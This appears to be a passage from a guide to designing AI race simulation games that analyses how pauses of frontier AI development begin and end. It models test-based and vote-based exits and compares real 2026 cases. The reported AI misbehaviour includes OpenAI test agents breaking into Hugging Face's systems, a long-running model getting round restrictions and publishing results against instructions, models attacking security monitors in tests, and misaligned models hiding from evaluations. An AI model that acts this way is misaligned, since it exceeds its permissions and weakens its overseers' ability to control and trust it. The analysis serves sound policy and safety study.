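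A distant end date creates a different problem for an international agreement, because secretly catching up becomes easier for a follower over time. In Gan's example, the time a follower needs to catch a stopped leader falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, which is still shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A.

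If a test decides when the pause ends, the length of the pause depends on the evidence. Suppose A may resume once the probability of misalignment is below 1%. A needs four months of clean results with the better tests and 23 with the weaker ones, by which time the state project would have overtaken it. If half of all misaligned models can hide from every available test, the probability never falls below 5.3%, so the pause never ends. A misaligned model can also pass the test. If A keeps retraining one without fixing its goals, and each version has a 20% chance of passing, there is a 49% chance that at least one of the first three will pass.

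A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Assessors of a safety case can consider more than a test score, and they could let A resume in stages, for example on isolated machines first. How often they accept sound and unsound cases depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose that each of three independent assessors has a 70% chance of accepting a sound case and a 20% chance of accepting an unsound one. If all three must agree, they accept 34% of sound cases and 0.8% of unsound ones. If two are enough, they accept 78% of sound cases and 10% of unsound ones.

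When a vote decides how a pause ends, the default matters most. If the United States and China must both agree each month to renew a 30-day pause, and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the pause has only an 11% chance of lasting six months. If both must instead agree to end it, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing in any month, the pause has a 61% chance of still being in force after a year. The state project gains on A throughout the pause, so China's player has a reason to vote to continue it whatever the evidence about A's model.

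Players often try to combine a test with a latest date, which works only if safety research is fast enough. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the final model starts out 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers must halve the danger almost six times. Even with every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 months. The rival's progress allows 30 months for the whole takeoff. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take 34 months, and no rule can satisfy both the test and the date.

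The order card therefore has to specify which promise gives way. It could let company A restart once outside evaluators have reproduced the cause of the deleted logs and confirmed the fix. If they haven't done so when the state project is one month from catching up, A could resume training under the 1.4-times limit but keep the suspect model shut down. A player who thinks this is reckless can demand a different rule before signing, while there is still a lead to bargain with.

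## Checking the model against real pauses

Most of the numbers behind company A's order card are guesses, including how long staff take to notice a problem, how quickly a stop takes effect, how much work it interrupts and what it costs. A designer can check them against four events in 2026. OpenAI suspended its staff's access to one model, and later stopped some of its training after models broke into other companies' systems. The US Commerce Department issued an order that took two Anthropic models off the market. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly asked AI companies to pause research on cryptography.

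Both of OpenAI's stops were safety pauses, because the company was responding to what its own models had done. The two government actions were security restrictions, intended to keep dangerous capabilities from criminals or foreign states. These actions can help a designer judge how fast officials can act and how far an order's effects can extend beyond its wording, but they are weak evidence of how officials would treat a misaligned model, because in both cases officials were worried about what people might do with the technology.

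### Sixty-eight days before the decisive alert

The dates below for the breach of Hugging Face's and other companies' systems come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | First sign of the unauthorised activity |
| Late May | An internal team observed some of it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
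| 5 July | Another alert; staff took an affected system offline and made repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | The decisive alert; staff began stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down the model family mainly responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model and its derivatives |
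| 29 July | Staff shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed |

The decisive alert came 68 days after the first sign, which is three-quarters of A's three-month lead over company B. A would keep its lead during such a delay because it would still be training, but a dangerous model would have more time to do harm. If A's model has a 5% chance each month of causing a disaster, the chance over 68 days is about 11%. Stopping on 27 June would have reduced it to 7.5%, and stopping in late May to about 2%. The hour that OpenAI now allows for raising and checking an alarm adds very little risk by comparison. A race game therefore needs to track both how long the suspect model runs before anyone stops it and how long A's own work is then paused.

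The observation in late May and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July each gave people at OpenAI a chance to act before 19 July, but none led to a lasting stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Counting 19 July, one signal in four led to a lasting stop. That suggests a 25% chance for each signal, but a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 1% to 80%. The sample is also biased. If staff had stopped the tests in May, there would have been no breach and probably no public report, so the cases outsiders can study tend to be those in which people missed the signs.

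The repairs of early July are the best real example of a stop that ended too soon. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests, and four days later the models broke into Hugging Face. The leaders handling the incident did not yet understand its wider significance, and a different team had seen some of the activity in May. A designer can reproduce this split in knowledge by giving one of A's players the May observation and another the June alert, without telling either that the other has relevant information. The early restart is also a reason to require A to find the cause before it resumes.

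Turning off the main model's family also took time, even though it was on OpenAI's own machines. Staff did not shut down the version they had missed until ten days after the decisive alert. If A is no faster, a third of its 30-day pause could pass before the suspect model is off. The facilitator should not treat the shutdown as complete when A's chief executive announces it.

OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore could not establish why earlier warnings had so little effect, which is what a designer most needs to know.

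### What the two-week pause stopped

After the breach, OpenAI first paused inference in its research clusters for any frontier-model run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

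*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on products for customers. A spokesperson later told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face". A player who heard only that remark would badly overestimate the pause, so any player who announces a pause should have to show the others the order card.

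It is also hard to identify what triggered OpenAI's pause. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its 7 August finding about Astra's cyber capabilities gave it a second reason for concern. But by its own account, OpenAI paused for two weeks after the breach and used the time to strengthen the security of its training systems. Most likely, the breach started the pause and the finding about Astra prolonged the restrictions. In a simulation, A could likewise pause because of the deleted logs and then stay paused because its testers find something else.

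OpenAI made the decision itself but has not said publicly who in the company made it. It has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A's order card needs to name who holds each power, and they should probably be different players. A head of research who held both would decide how long a pause lasts while having the most to lose from a long one.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, did not join the pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. B's player can likewise tell A in good faith that B's guardrails prevent such misbehaviour, and A would then have to show that those guardrails have the same weakness.

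### The restart and the cost

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 40 days after the decisive alert. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published four days later, says the company had first put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by 1 September it believed that Astra had. It still planned to release Astra soon, with the most advanced cyber capabilities initially limited to a small group of testers. This plan was consistent with OpenAI's condition for going ahead, which concerned the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. If an exit condition required a model to become less capable, no model worth releasing would ever meet it.

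Part of OpenAI's evidence came from a test modelled on the breach, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but zero attempts in 100 runs, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test may also miss faults unlike the breach, such as Astra covertly doing worse work on some safety research.

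The cost is only partly known. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is far less than the $2 billion assumed earlier for a 30-day pause at A, but it excludes the cost of delayed products and of the staff OpenAI moved to security and safety work. OpenAI said only that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". A designer therefore has no good reason to replace the $2 billion with the smaller figure.

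The new monitoring, with its 20% overhead in computing power, may eventually delay A's work more than the pause did. If all of A's work needed such monitoring and A had no spare computers, A could do only five-sixths as much work as before (1 ÷ 1.2). After 12 weeks, it would have lost two weeks of work, as in a complete two-week stop. If only half of its work needed monitoring, it would lose the same amount after 22 weeks. A player who objects to a short pause but readily accepts permanent monitoring may have overlooked this delay.

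Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. If A restarts its model with similar monitors, a false alarm could interrupt an ambulance dispatcher mid-shift.

### OpenAI's earlier suspension of a long-running model

Before the breach, OpenAI had stopped its staff from using a model because of how it behaved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which was general-purpose and designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, it got around restrictions that would have made earlier models give up. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only on an internal channel, but it also published them on a public website.

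OpenAI suspended internal access to the model. Staff turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. They also built a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions, since steps that each seem harmless can add up to a harmful result. They reran a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that there had been no serious circumvention since.

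This is close to what a designer would want A to do with its suspect model, and it shows that a pause can have a clear purpose. The investigators had records of particular failures, time to study them and a way to try the fix on the same cases. But they also wrote the tests, built the safeguards and judged how serious the remaining failures were. If A's exit condition works the same way, someone outside A should choose at least some of the sessions to rerun.

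The suspension was narrow in scope, and OpenAI did not say who ordered it, when it began or how long it lasted. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day its investigators connected the company's test agents to the Hugging Face breach. Its monitors had not covered the tests those agents were running. A designer could let A's players fix one model while another develops a similar fault in a part of the company that nobody is watching.

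### The Commerce Department's order

The US government can stop a model much faster than OpenAI noticed the problem with its own. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, and it disabled them for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

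The workaround for Fable 5's safeguards that alarmed officials came from Amazon researchers, who had used it to find software flaws. Nobody had accused either model of pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and its staff kept working on Fable 5's safeguards.

The order also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. That could be a serious problem in A's emergency if the engineers who best understand the suspect model are not American. A facilitator who uses this kind of order should tell A's player what share of the safety team the order locks out, and let the player ask for an exemption.

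Anthropic complied but disputed the evidence. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and at first officials described the problem only verbally. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of all new frontier models. In later tests, it found that much weaker models could identify the same flaws. This account comes from Anthropic, whose best products were off the market, and the government has not published a detailed case of its own.

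The government restored access in stages, letting some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. Users regained Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and more joint research. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Secretary cited an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks". It remains unclear whether the classifier, the promises or the weakness of the original evidence mattered most.

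Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, because the government trusted the people who would use it. This makes sense when the danger is misuse, but much less sense for A's suspect model, which could be dangerous however trustworthy the dispatchers were. The 18 days the controls lasted are also a poor estimate of how long a safety pause would last, because Anthropic knew exactly which technique it had to block, whereas A's engineers would first have to find out why the agents deleted their logs.

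### The request to pause cryptography research

The NSA's reported request concerned a field of research rather than a model. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes an early December report in The New York Times that the agency had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to stop work on cryptography and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could weaken encryption.

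It is unknown whether anyone paused. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December that did not announce a pause. The companies had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI.

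Anthropic and OpenAI argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports their argument because a third group might do the same. But VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a pause would leave less to steal. A designer who includes a request to pause should therefore decide beforehand how likely the rival state is to make the discovery independently and how likely it is to steal it. A pause helps if theft is the main danger, but if independent discovery is, the government gains more by helping people replace the vulnerable encryption.

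Limiting work to a small team may also slow progress less than expected. Ten people with thousands of AI agents could make faster progress than a large department without them, so a simulated order that limits staff should also limit computing power.

A secret request is useful in a race game because it separates what players do from what their rivals can see. If player A pauses privately, player B cannot respond to the pause or treat it as evidence that A is worried. If the news leaks and the government disputes it, B may not believe that A paused. VandeHei reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several models, so outsiders may know about only some of the pauses.

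### How much of A's lead these delays would use

The table compares the known intervals with A's three-month lead over B, counted as 91 days.

| Interval | Length | Share of the lead | Effect on A's position if the same happened to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first sign to the decisive alert | 68 days | 75% | None, because A keeps training |
| Alert to the last known shutdown of the main model's family | 10 days | 11% | Small, if A can use other models |
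| OpenAI's pause in some reinforcement learning | 14 days | 15% | Some loss, though other work continues |
| Alert to the restart of OpenAI's large run | 40 days | 44% | Some loss, though smaller runs continue |
| Commerce Department's controls | 18 days | 20% | Lost sales; research can continue |

Each share is the part of its lead that A would lose if it stopped completely for that long while B carried on. A would lose less in a partial pause. Suppose that A and B normally advance at the same pace, that the paused reinforcement learning accounts for half of A's progress, and that the largest run alone accounts for a quarter. If A stops all of the reinforcement learning for 14 days, then holds back only the largest run for another 26, it loses 7 days of progress and then 6.5. The total loss over the 40 days is 13.5 days of progress, or about 15% of A's lead.

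OpenAI has not published such shares, so these are assumptions, but they show how a company could truthfully announce a long pause and lose little by it. A designer who entered "40 days" as a complete stop would make the loss from pausing look almost three times as large. Assuming that the danger also stopped completely for those 40 days would overstate the benefit.

A's actual order is much broader than OpenAI's pause, so its 30 days could cost A more than OpenAI's 40 did.

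### Why these pauses say little about a long halt

OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can interrupt valuable training and resume it later. The company chose what to stop, decided when its own safeguards were good enough and could change its mind at any time. An international halt would have to last much longer and bind companies and governments that do not trust one another. OpenAI did not have to persuade rivals to stop, let foreign inspectors into its data centres or find out whether others were cheating.

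A short pause also ends before some of the main problems of a long one appear. At the growth rates used earlier, developers' effective computing power rises 15-fold in a year but only about 11% in two weeks. Nobody could learn from an 11% increase whether a much larger jump is dangerous. Two weeks is also too short for a competitor to build a secret data centre, or for a new government to take office and abandon the agreement.

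The Next Web doubted in August that OpenAI's restraint over Astra would last under commercial pressure. OpenAI restarted on 28 August. It may have finished the necessary work by then, or accepted a lower standard because of competition. To tell which, outsiders would need to see its requirements and the evidence that it had met them.

Perfect compliance in one short pause is weak evidence about how a long halt would go. Suppose six companies agree to stop for a year, and each has an independent 95% chance of complying in each two-week period. The chance that all six comply throughout is about 0.03% (0.95¹⁵⁶, since six companies must each comply for 26 periods). If each company's chance per period is 99.9% instead, the chance that all six comply throughout is 86%. One company's successful two-week pause is almost equally likely in both cases, so a designer cannot use it to choose between the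 two rates. Real companies would also influence one another, and a single violation could lead the rest to resume.

The cases are more useful for modelling the first weeks of a simulated pause than the later months. A designer can give A's staff several early warnings that they may ignore, let a government order take effect the same day and make the shutdown of A's own copies take up to ten days. The compliance rate in later months has to remain an assumption, and running the game at both 95% and 99.9% would show how much the result depends on it.
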